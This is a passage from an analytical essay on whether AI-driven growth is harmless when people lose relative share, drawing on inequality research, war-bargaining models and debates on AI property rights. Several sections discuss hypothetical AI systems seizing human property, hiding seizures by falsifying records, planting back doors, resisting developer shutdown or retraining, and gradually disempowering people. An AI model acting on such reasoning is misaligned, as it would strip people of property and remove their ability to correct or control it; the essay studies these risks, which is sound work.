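This displacement is a main theme of Milanovic's *The Great Global Transformation* (2025). He argues that for two centuries almost everyone in the richest fifth of the world lived in the West or Japan. Now large numbers of Chinese are entering that group, followed by Indians, Vietnamese and others, and parts of the Western middle class are dropping to lower positions. He thinks the dissatisfaction of those who are dropping helped to upset the politics of Western democracies.

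People can fall in world income rank without losing any income, and most never learn their rank. A lower rank can still affect what they can buy. In an example Fortune (2023) reports from one of Milanovic's essays, a German worker who could once have afforded four luxurious weeks in Thailand has to settle for a shorter or cheaper trip, because more people around the world can now pay for one. Good hotels on Thai beaches are partly a positional good, so the worker loses something even if her wages keep up with prices at home.

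### Votes in groups and places that fell behind

If relative decline has political effects of its own, they should be easier to find within countries, since people mostly compare themselves with their neighbours. In *Positional Deprivation and Support for Radical Right and Radical Left Parties* (2019), the political scientist Brian Burgoon and three colleagues studied "positional deprivation", their term for when incomes at one point in a distribution grow more slowly than incomes elsewhere in it. They built a national version of the elephant curve for each of 20 European countries and matched these curves to surveys that asked people which party they supported.

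Positional deprivation measures how far income growth in each tenth of a country's income distribution fell short of growth in the average, richest or poorest tenth. By this measure, a group that gained 10% while the average group gained 25% is more deprived than one that gained 5% while the average gained 8%, even though its own income grew faster. An earlier version of the paper, *Radical Right Populism and the Role of Positional Deprivation and Inequality* (Burgoon, van Noort and colleagues, 2018), found that people in groups with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right.

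This is a correlation, and the score is assigned to each tenth of the population rather than to individuals. A person may have lost her job while her tenth did well, or may have moved from one tenth to another between surveys. People in tenths with slow income growth could also support radical parties for other reasons, such as living in declining regions.

Research on American trade comes closer to identifying a cause. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines whether places that faced more competition from Chinese imports voted differently in congressional and presidential elections from 2000 to 2016. Benevit, in *What are the political consequences of the growing exposure to imports*, gives the sample as 432 congressional districts. Simply comparing districts could mislead, because local industries may have been failing anyway and imports may have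 filled the gap. Autor and colleagues therefore isolated the part of the increase in competition that came from outside the United States.

Autor and colleagues found that exposed areas moved away from moderates. Districts that were mostly white or already Republican became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those that were already Democratic or where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. In presidential elections, exposed counties shifted towards the Republican candidate. They call the evidence for this realignment "strong though not definitive".

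The study is good evidence that economic shocks change votes, but weak evidence about relative decline. Import competition closed factories and put people out of work, so many voters in these districts had suffered absolute losses. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues interpret the results as a response to "adverse economic conditions". The study also compares places, so it cannot show whether the people who changed their votes had lost work or were neighbours worried about the town.

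Trade and slow income growth also explain only part of the change in Western politics. The World Inequality Report's *Political Cleavages* describes a similar realignment of voters in almost all of the 21 Western democracies it covers, despite their different histories and party systems. It links the realignment to conflicts over social and cultural questions, to parties' growing agreement on economic policy, and to the spread of education.

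Whatever moved these voters, they still had influence. Milanovic observes that populist movements often fail to win office, and that those that do adopt policies much like the ones they attacked. Yet he credits them with forcing established parties to accept tariffs and tighter immigration limits. Western workers whose share of income fell could still threaten to vote politicians out. Globalization therefore gives us little evidence about what happens to people who lose that ability along with their share of income.

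### Separating a small gain from a falling share

This history is hard to use against the harmlessness claim because the groups that fell behind in the West also gained little in absolute terms. The bottom 60% of Americans gained about 1% a year, while at the running case's growth rate the non-owners would more than quadruple their income in the same twenty years. Americans may have been angry because others gained more, because they gained so little, or because many families became poorer, which the average conceals. A defender of Premise 2 can therefore accept every result above and attribute the anger to the weak gains.

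Positional deprivation does not settle the matter by itself, because a group's score rises both when others do better and when the group does worse. A simple model makes the problem clearer:

support for radical parties = a + b × own growth + c × (others' growth − own growth)

Here b measures the effect of people's own gains and c the effect of falling behind others. If only absolute position matters, c is zero. But when a group's own growth slows and others' growth stays the same, both terms change. To estimate c separately, researchers need groups whose own incomes grew equally fast while incomes around them grew at different rates. For example, they could compare machinists in two countries whose incomes all grew 2% a year, while the average household's income grew 2% a year in the first country and 5% in the second. If machinists in the second country turned to radical parties more often,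 and the countries were otherwise similar, relative decline would be the likely reason. Ideally, the data would follow the same people for many years.

Even a good estimate of c from Europe might not apply to the running case. People who gain 8% a year may not care that someone else gains 20%, even if people who gain 1% a year resent a neighbour's 5%. We therefore need evidence from places where incomes grew fast and very unequally.

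China is the most obvious candidate. Between 1988 and 2008, incomes in the middle of the urban distribution nearly tripled, according to the World Bank summary, while those of the richest tenth rose more than sixfold, according to Corlett's figures. China has no competitive national elections, so we cannot look for discontent in votes, but Milanovic describes growing discontent among people who fear that the rich will dominate the Communist Party and decide the country's direction. If he is right, these people are worried about influence during one of the fastest rises in living standards in history. This is closer to what critics of AI-driven inequality predict than anything in the American data, but it is one scholar's reading of Chinese politics.

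Rural India may be a better place to test the question. In Milanovic's update, incomes grew between 2008 and 2018 by just under 5% a year in the countryside and 8% in the cities. At those rates, rural incomes rose by about 60% over the decade, while urban incomes more than doubled. India also has competitive elections, so researchers could compare rural areas that grew equally fast near cities that grew at different rates. If people near the fastest-growing cities were no more discontented than people near slower-growing ones, that would support Premise 2.

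### Asia's gains and the West's relative loss

Defenders of globalization reply that the discussion gives too much weight to people who were rich by world standards. Corlett cites figures showing that the share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from 37% in the late 1980s to 19% in 2008. Brookings reports that global inequality has fallen substantially since 2000, because first China and then India grew much faster than the advanced economies. Milanovic told Fortune that the end of the West's long dominance of the world's top incomes was "very good news".

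This is persuasive as a judgement about the overall outcome. On the priority view, a few hundred dollars matters far more to someone living on $791 a year than to someone with ten times as much. The sufficiency view leads to a similar conclusion, since many of the Asians who gained had been well below any plausible threshold for having enough. A German who gives up two weeks in Thailand so that a Chinese family can afford its first holiday has at most a weak complaint.

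The reply is harder to apply to AI. Much of what the West's lower middle class lost in relative terms under globalization went to people who had been poorer than they were, whereas the non-owners in the running case lose share to owners who were already much richer per person. Rapid growth in poor countries could make AI's effects resemble those of globalization in Asia, but only if people in those countries receive a good part of the gains.

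A good overall outcome also does not answer every complaint within a rich country. An American who lost her factory job can be glad that Chinese workers escaped poverty and still ask why the richest tenth of Americans, whose incomes rose by 68%, did not use some of that gain to compensate her. Her baseline is what she would have received if her own country had divided the gains from trade differently, and growth in Asia does not change that.

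## Testing whether safety depends on relative power

American workers who lost share during globalization could still rely on courts and police to protect their homes and savings. Countries have no such protection from one another, so scholars of international relations have long studied what happens when a country grows richer but a rival's wealth grows faster. Their work bears mainly on Premise 3, that the gains are secure. It also gives people a reason to worry about their share even if they care only about how much they have.

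### Why a country might turn down a gain

Suppose a trade agreement would raise one country's income by 10% and its neighbour's by 50%. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that the first country might refuse to sign, because the neighbour could use its larger gain to become the stronger of the two. Grieco was defending realism, the view that states must provide their own security because no world government will. He wrote, as quoted in Open University course material, that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities". Kenneth Waltz, another realist, thought that two states would not cooperate, even for large gains to both, if each feared how the other would use its new strength.

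Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that this fear matters less often than realists suppose. It obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among three or more, because a country that rejects every deal in which its partner gains more will fall behind the countries that sign. The running case has only two groups, so it resembles the two-state case, where Snidal agrees with the realists. It would look more like the many-state case if the owners were rivals and some wanted the non-owners as allies.

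The realists and their critics mostly traced their disagreement to what states want, but Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints states face. In his model, a partner's larger gain does no harm if the partner would lose more than it gained by using force. If the partner could benefit from using force, it can use its advantage to demand more later, so even a state that wants only to be rich has to pay attention to relative gains. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to worry about relative gains.

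Powell's approach separates two premises of the harmlessness claim. A non-owner who accepts Premise 2 and cares only about her own income would still have to consider the owners' 9,400 if they could use it to take her part of the 600.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the distinction between absolute and relative gains is more misleading than helpful, because when a good is divided, a larger share for one party always means a smaller share for another. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed their existing border, which left India with less than it wanted. The goodwill that followed was a benefit of the agreement, but it did not change how the territory was divided. By the same reasoning, cheap medicine would be a benefit of advanced AI, but control of the police would still have to be divided.

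### A promise the stronger side cannot keep

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so fear of a rising rival does not by itself explain why anyone would fight. Some peaceful division would leave both sides better off, and the rising side could offer enough to keep the declining side content. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such an offer may fail. The rising side will be stronger later and cannot bind itself now to keep the bargain then. This commitment problem can arise even if both sides understand each other's aims perfectly and want to avoid a fight.

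A numerical example, based on the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), shows how this works. Two sides divide a pie of 1 in every period. Each values a pie in the next period at 0.9 of a pie now, so the whole stream of pies is worth 10 today. A fight gives everything to the winner for good but destroys 20% of every pie. For a side whose chance of winning is p:

value of fighting = p × (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8p

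A side with a 0.6 chance can therefore expect 4.8 from fighting now. Suppose its chance will drop to 0.06 in the next period and stay there. Fighting will then be worth only 0.48. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and the other side can only give in or fight, so the rising side will later take everything beyond that 0.48. The most it can credibly offer today is the whole of the current pie plus the discounted value of what it will leave later:

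best credible offer = 1 + (0.9 × 0.48) = 1.43

Since 1.43 is far below 4.8, no deal holds, and the declining side fights while it still has the advantage. Powell also considers a more generous limit, in which the rising side might share what both save by not fighting, though it still cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could win by force. Under this limit the best offer rises to 3.23, which is still below 4.8.

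Fearon argues that a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Before 1914, for instance, a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worth little to Austria, because Austria would have had to give way to a stronger Russia anyway. Likewise, a non-owner may lose out without any violence, for example through a new tax that she and her neighbours can no longer stop.

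Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The 4.8 figure is based on the assumption that victory settles the division forever. If the losing side could still recover and grow strong, victory would only delay its rise, and the declining side would have less reason to fight.

### Losses too small to fight over

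The result changes if power shifts slowly. Suppose the declining side's chance drops only from 0.6 to 0.55. Fighting in the next period will be worth 4.4, so the best credible offer is now:

1 + (0.9 × 4.4) = 4.96

This is more than 4.8, so peace holds. If the declining side starts at 0.6, it will accept a drop of up to about 0.07 in one period.

Small drops still add up, however. Nine drops of 0.06 take the chance from 0.6 to 0.06, the same total fall that caused a fight when it came all at once, but peace holds at every step. To keep the peace, the rising side has to compensate the declining side during the decline. If it offers the least that avoids a fight, the declining side gets 0.91 of the first pie and 0.53 of the ninth. After that, the declining side gets about 0.05 of every pie, because it has no further loss of power to be compensated for.

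A declining side that bargains hard at every step and benefits from the early payments has not been cheated, since the payments are worth exactly the 4.8 that it could have fought for. This is less reassuring for people born after the ninth step, who start life with 0.05 of the pie and no means of getting more. A large, disorganised group might also fail to demand its 0.91 in the first place.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts power, as when a country gives up territory that helps it defend the rest. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which the stronger side keeps asking for a little more and the other side keeps giving in, even though each concession invites the next demand. They avoid war as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. A fight may break out over a concession that changes the odds abruptly, such as a mountain pass.

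Something similar could happen with AI. A public might let systems run by the owners take over tax collection, then court administration, then most policing, without finding any one step worth a general strike. People would have the strongest reason to resist a step that ended their ability to resist, but they would have to recognise it in time.

Past economic change has mostly been slow. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large and rapid economic shifts in power between states are exceedingly rare. Advanced AI may be an exception, and the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says there is a significant risk that a state would attack before a rival could develop superhuman AI. A slow shift makes a fight less likely, but it is not necessarily safer for the weaker side, because it can still leave that side with almost nothing it can defend.

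### When the pie grows

A pie of constant size is unfair to the rising-tide argument, which depends on growth. To allow for growth, we can compare what a group could expect if bargaining broke down, before subtracting the costs of a fight:

fallback = chance of prevailing × total income

The contest function from the test of influence turns the two groups' incomes into chances. In the running case, this gives:

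| How power tracks wealth | Chance before AI | Chance after AI | Fallback before AI | Fallback after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for one (m = 1) | 60% | 6% | 60 | 600 |
| Wealth squared (m = 2) | 69% | 0.4% | 69 | 41 |

If power is proportional to wealth, the rising-tide argument holds for security. The non-owners are much weaker than before relative to the owners, but they can secure ten times as much income. If power is proportional to the square of wealth, they can secure less than they could before AI, although their actual income is 600.

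The general condition is that the non-owners' chance of prevailing must shrink by a smaller factor than total income grows. Total income grows 100-fold here, so their chance must stay above a hundredth of what it was. With these incomes, it does if m is below about 1.8.

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between people who own advanced AI and people who do not, and m could rise if machines replaced soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders. The model also measures strength only by income, but a poor group with many members in the army may be stronger than its income suggests.

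The fallback also helps show when the owners would gain from using force. Powell (1996) argues that the danger of war depends on the gap between what each side holds and what it could win. If m is 1, the non-owners hold 6% of income and have a 6% chance of prevailing, so a fight would on average give the owners the same 94% of a smaller total. If m is 2, the non-owners' chance falls to 0.4% while their share stays at 6%, so the owners would on average gain from any fight that destroyed less than about 5.6% of total income.

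The owners would not gain from a more destructive fight, but they may not need to start one. In Fearon's model, the stronger side takes more and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight. If a fight would destroy 20% of income, the non-owners would do better to give in whenever they could keep more than 80% of their fallback. That threshold is 480 if m is 1, but only about 32 if m is 2.

It therefore matters who has to act first. Owners can end a public benefit by no longer paying it, but to take non-owners' houses they have to send someone to evict the non-owners. Two non-owners with the same income may differ greatly in how secure they are if one lives on a monthly payment and the other owns a house and some land.

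Growth also affects whether the non-owners should resist at the start. Suppose the whole change happens in one step, m is 1, and the discount factor and the cost of fighting are as before. If victory would give the non-owners the same booming economy, fighting early is worth about 43,000 to them over the whole future, while the best credible offer is worth about 4,400, so they should fight. But if fighting would prevent the growth altogether, it is worth only 480, and they should accept the offer.

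If m is 2, fighting is worth about 550 to the non-owners even when it prevents the growth, while the offer is worth only about 390. They would do better to give up the AI economy than to enter it with so little power. This assumes, as in Fearon's model, that the owners later take as much as they can without provoking a fight.

### What can protect the weaker side

Fearon's result holds only if no third party can enforce the bargain. He compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. An effective sheriff solves their problem. The law that Barnett relies on could protect the non-owners in the same way, provided that the courts, police and army did not come to depend on the owners.

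A weaker side is also safer when defending is easier than attacking, as Jervis (1978) argued about states. In Fearon's model, suppose two equally strong sides would each lose 0.15 of the pie by fighting, whoever wins. If the attacker wins 70% of the time, each side needs at least 0.55 of the pie to make attacking unattractive, and no division gives both of them that much. If the attacker wins 40% of the time, each side needs 0.25, so many unequal divisions are stable. Jervis thought that geography and technology decide whether attacking or defending is easier. An AI system would favour attack if it made people's assets easy to find and seize, and defence if it made accounts very hard to break into.

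Repeated dealing protects people who can retaliate. A shopkeeper who overcharges loses customers, and a government that cuts pensions may lose the next election. But repetition does not help Fearon's gunslingers, because the one who dies cannot punish the other. Similarly, future elections would not deter owners who could abolish them and no longer needed anyone's work.

Peace is more likely when fighting would destroy a lot, but the weaker side can still lose property. In the first example, the sudden drop from 0.6 to 0.06 would not cause a fight if fighting destroyed at least 82% of the pie. The declining side would then end up with about 1% of each later pie, compared with about 5% after the slow decline, because it would get even less by resisting. The threat of destruction helps the weaker side when the stronger side would have to start the fight.

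Losses also deter decision-makers less when other people bear them. Powell shows that a ruling group may choose a war that is bad for its own country. Suppose the group takes 90% of the country's resources while it holds power and 10% after losing it. It has an even chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. If it has a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources, it can expect 59% of the original total from fighting, but only 50% from peace, even if the other country hands over everything. A faction of AI owners might similarly seize property, even if this badly damaged the economy, if doing so kept rival owners out of power.

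Keeping the peace can be expensive too. Powell finds that if both sides are patient, at least one prefers to attack when the cost of guarding against each other exceeds the damage from fighting. President Dwight Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. Owners who spent heavily every year guarding data centres against sabotage might likewise prefer to remove the threat permanently, for instance by taking away the non-owners' freedom to organise.

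The rising side can solve part of the problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. AI owners could similarly give non-owners voting shares, control of some computing power or a constitutional veto. Cash would be a weaker guarantee, because the owners could stop paying it once they were strong enough.

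Such a transfer can benefit both sides. If it kept the declining side's chance of winning a fight at 0.55 instead of letting it drop to 0.06, the rising side could expect peace to yield 5.2 over the whole future, compared with 3.2 from a fight. The declining side would still receive 0.44 of each later pie. But this works only if the rising side cannot take back what it transferred.

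## Judging whether the strong would respect the property of the weak

Voting shares or computing power would protect the non-owners only as long as stronger parties did not seize these assets. Barnett expects the law to restrain the strong, as it does now. The dispute is whether the law would still restrain them if they were AI systems, or the few people who controlled those systems.

### Property as a coordination point

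*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize, makes the fullest argument that the strong would continue to respect the property of the weak. Assadi wants the law to let advanced AI systems earn wages and own things. He expects them to end up with most of the world's property whatever the law says, while humans live on rents, dividends and interest. He argues that AI systems with property of their own would still leave human property alone, because taking it would frighten every other owner.

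Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against Alaska. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because people in Ohio would wonder whether they were next. Owners who feared losing their businesses would stop investing in them, so even people who kept their property would find less to buy.

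On this view, secure property is a coordination point, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it too. The strong can follow it without liking the weak, sharing their values or trading with them. Assadi links his argument to "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 piece by the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it more important for people to share a legal system with robots than to share values with them.

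In the running case, the parties with the other 9,400 would lose by taking the non-owners' 600 if the resulting alarm cut total income by more than 6%. If the non-owners' share had already fallen to 0.3%, a cut of just over 0.3% would be enough. A small share is therefore safer in one respect, because there is less to gain by taking it.

This calculation treats the strong as a single party. An owner with an income of 100 who seized another 100 would end up with 188 even if the whole economy shrank by 6%, because everyone else would bear most of the loss. The other owners would have a reason to stop him, but they would have to act on it.

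### Assadi's own exceptions

The argument holds only if there are many AI systems that rely on one another. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have no other owners to frighten by seizing property. Such a system might emerge from a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly without needing more chips. Assadi puts the chance of one at 5% to 10%.

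AI systems might also become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rules among themselves. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties hide information and struggle to commit to future actions. AI systems could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

Finally, AI systems might respect one another's property but not that of humans. Assadi thinks they are less likely to make this distinction if they join the economy gradually and work in organisations that include people. As a comparison, he says Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man may never understand Amazon's legal structures. Assadi also warns that denying AI systems rights would make the distinction between them and humans more obvious.

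The ice-cream seller is safe partly because he and Amazon are subject to the same police and courts, which neither of them controls. He would be less safe if Amazon controlled the police and courts.

### Whether idle people would be an obvious exception

Daniel Filan raised a harder objection with Assadi in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP. If humans did no useful work, AI systems could take their property without threatening anyone useful. An AI that did useful work might see the seizure and consider itself no less safe.

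Assadi replied that a weaker AI system earning wages today can expect newer models to replace it, leaving it with savings but no job. If AI systems had already adopted a rule that those who don't work can't keep their property, it would lose those savings. The rule would be bad for anyone, human or machine, who expected to stop working.

Filan then imagined AI systems that could never become obsolete and that do 60% of the work, while weaker systems do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker systems might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing humans robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems, unlike human conquerors, could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to leave nothing worth taking. The two agreed that nobody knows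 how well future computers will be protected.

Filan also asked about animals, since people who expect powerful AI should hesitate to kill pigs if fear of setting a precedent restrains the strong. Assadi replied that pigs cannot understand a trade or respect anyone's rights in return. He added that most people have never thought about what AI systems might learn from their example, whereas AI systems would know that stronger successors were coming. But most people who work on AI risk also know this, and Filan noted that most of them are not vegetarians. This counts against Assadi's reply, because it suggests that someone can foresee a stronger successor without treating the weak any differently.

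Once someone has violated property rights, others have less reason to respect them. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AI systems might police one another to protect property rights.

He also accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be profitable, and he expects some people to lose theirs in future wars and revolutions. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at very roughly 5% to 10% if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Those figures exclude milder losses, such as a non-owner surviving but losing some or all of her 600.

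### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also recommend property rights for AI systems, but they rely on trade to keep the peace. They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer will want to shut down or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently.

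| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

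Courts can enforce small contracts, however. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

Trade makes peace possible in this model but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by staying peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10%.

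The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges required, but if exchanges are rare, no number is enough. One exchange a week brings in 156 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, an endless stream of such payments is worth about 3,120 today, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. With ten exchanges a week, the stream is worth about 31,200, so peace is far more profitable.

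A bigger problem is that humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI might hire people to look after its servers because it had more valuable things to do.

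But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems may never run short of time as a lawyer does, because they can copy themselves. They also accept that if humans had nothing to offer, AI systems would again do best to seize what humans own.

Assadi's argument can apply to people who have nothing to sell, but only if there are many AI systems that might alarm one another. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on this, because they treat all AI systems as one player. Neither argument gives a single dominant AI a reason to respect the property of people who have nothing to sell.

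### Doubts that ownership would mean anything

*On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while someone powerful enforces them. In one of its examples, a board tells a chief executive to step down after he has made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself. The law is on the board's side, but he has little reason to leave. The essay allows that many AI systems might respect one another's property, but humans would have no part in that arrangement, just as dogs that mark trees have no part in human contracts.

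A reply beneath the essay describes how money might still survive. Companies might train AI systems to follow written rules, including rules against breaking national law. The executives, shareholders and officials able to change those rules would mostly be rich, and they would want to preserve the order that made them rich. This is plausible, but it protects a non-owner's savings more than her benefits, because rich people rely on property law themselves and few of them rely on welfare payments.

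In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that property would be secure, though he does not object to inequality as such. He would gladly accept a thousandfold gain and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies, if the political system were stable enough for him to enjoy it. He therefore accepts much of Premise 2, that only absolute position matters, but not Premise 3, that the gains are secure.

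Mowshowitz points out that some writers who expect property rights to survive also call for heavy taxes on wealth, which he considers the "nice" way of not respecting property. He doubts that voters could control such taxes once they had neither economic nor military power. If AI systems could own property, he would expect them eventually to take humans' property but not one another's. He thinks groups with wealth but little power have often had their property taken in this way.

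Assadi and Mowshowitz disagree about how an AI with savings would see a seizure of human wealth. It would be alarmed if it thought of itself as an owner, but it might feel no threat if it thought of itself mainly as an AI. How people build and employ AI systems could affect how those systems see themselves.

For a seizure to alarm others, they also have to learn of it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy and neighbouring galaxies may not find out for millions of years. On Earth, an AI might hide a seizure by falsifying ownership records.

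### Losing property lawfully

People can also lose wealth without anyone breaking the law. Assadi's argument gives them less protection here, because other owners see nothing unusual happening.

Suppose the non-owners hold 6% of the shares in the AI companies. Each year the companies create new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones and give them to executives or AI systems. After thirty years, the non-owners hold 1.4%, even though nobody has taken any of their shares. If total profits grew tenfold over the same period, their dividends would still more than double.

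Competition could have the same effect. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning capital would not be enough to keep humans in control of an AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. New kinds of capital may appear quickly, and AI systems may spot the good investments before people do. *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could also find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. The law protects people from fraud, but it gives much less protection to someone who accepts a bad offer from a party that understands her better than she understands herself.

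Benefits paid from taxes have a further weakness, which Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax on capital, she might put all her new investment in the other. At a 5% rate of return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take a year at most. Fast growth could therefore make it much harder for one country to keep taxing AI profits, even though growth is what makes generous benefits affordable.

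A change in the rules causes more alarm when it affects powerful people too. A tax on all dividends would anger the owners as well as the non-owners, but a tax on accounts that the government had opened for people without jobs would anger only the non-owners, who might no longer be able to stop it.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

A non-owner who lives on benefits depends on the government having reasons to pay her. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to have fewer such reasons. Oil-funded states are a rough comparison, since a government with enough oil revenue can pay its officials and police without taxing the public.

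People in such states need not be poor. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services and give their citizens little say over policy, which is close to what relative disempowerment would look like. Norway combines oil wealth with democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. It is better evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall than that citizens can gain or keep power once nobody needs their work.

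Even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, while an AI-funded state might not. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* lists several sources of human control over states: people do the state's thinking, staff its security forces, can revolt, and can vote leaders out. The commenter expects all of these to weaken at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. If so, a non-owner whose vote had stopped mattering could not count on soldiers to refuse an order to evict her.

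Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about the period before that. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as an incentive to work hard. That makes it especially important to set up guarantees while voters can still insist on them.

### Giving recipients some control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of supporting people whose labour has lost its value. It ranks them by how much control recipients have over the capital that produces the income. The first two columns of the table below follow the paper's scale, and the third gives a likely way for each kind of support to fail.

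| Form of support | What recipients control | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private charity | Nothing | Donors lose interest |
| Basic income, paid in cash | Their votes for the government that pays it | The government cuts it, or the taxed capital moves abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that owns shares in companies | The government keeps the dividends |
| Personal capital | Their own dividends and, if the shares carry votes, a say in the companies | Companies issue new shares to others, or owners sell too cheaply |
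| Personal capital with a switch | In addition, the power to shut down or destroy particular equipment | Companies move production to equipment without switches |

A sovereign fund has an advantage over a tax because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. Personal ownership of capital also removes the government as an intermediary. Trammell and Ho compare switching off equipment to going on strike, since both stop production until someone listens. They concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly, but they include it to show how far direct control could go.

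The state could also hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why people might buy too few. One is that widespread ownership protects everyone from a powerful few, so each buyer would pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

Trammell and Ho answer the fear that people without leverage will lose everything by pointing out that nearly every developed country supports large groups whose work has little market value, including disabled people and above all the elderly. This is evidence that a state can keep paying people it doesn't need. The elderly are a weak test, because they are numerous and vote. Disabled people are a better test because many cannot threaten to strike, and rich countries have still supported them for generations.

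Their support may still depend on taxpayers wanting the system for themselves, since any of them could have an accident tomorrow or have a disabled child. The AI owners would lack that motive, because a billionaire whose fortune could support his family for a thousand years has no such worry. Trammell and Ho suggest that such transfers could also last because each rich taxpayer pays to avoid being punished by the others for cheating. But they add that the rich could keep charity going forever by the same logic, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on that.

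### Power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep some power after their work had lost its value. They say a group can have power because others need it for production or because it can cause destruction. Most people might keep some ability to destroy, or a society might deliberately give it to them. They compare this to people going to the gym after the physical work that once kept them fit disappeared. They hope for a form of disruption strong enough to win people a say in laws and resources but not strong enough to devastate the world.

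The commenter who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that biological weapons, which Trammell and Patel mention as an example of destructive power, endanger people far more than a state that runs on machines. The commenter adds that if large numbers of people could threaten the state, it would have a reason to watch them closely, confine them or reduce their number.

Switches on machines address the first reply, because they threaten production rather than human lives, but they don't address the second. Companies would prefer to build new factories without switches, and the police would investigate anyone who talked about using one. A single switch would also achieve little, so non-owners would have to act together, as strikers do. The threat is most useful if the law recognises it in advance, as many countries recognise a right to strike, and if people can carry it out without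 destroying what they live on.

### Testing a particular guarantee

Someone assessing a concrete promise can start by finding out who would enforce it. A court judgment helps only if officials carry it out, so it matters whether the police depend on the party that broke the promise. If AI systems do the policing, it also matters whose instructions they follow and who can change those instructions.

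She should then work out how breaking the promise would harm those who broke it. The harm might be lost trade, idle factories, a fall in share prices or defeat at the next election. Each of these can disappear, so she should ask which would remain once nobody needed the non-owners' work.

Finally, it matters who else would be alarmed if the property were taken. Suppose two people outside the group of powerful owners have the same income. One receives a monthly payment under a law that parliament can amend by a simple majority. The other holds ordinary voting shares in the same companies as the powerful owners. If the government stopped the payment, it would save money and worry mainly the other recipients. If it cancelled the shares, every shareholder would fear for their own, including rival owners with the means to fight back.

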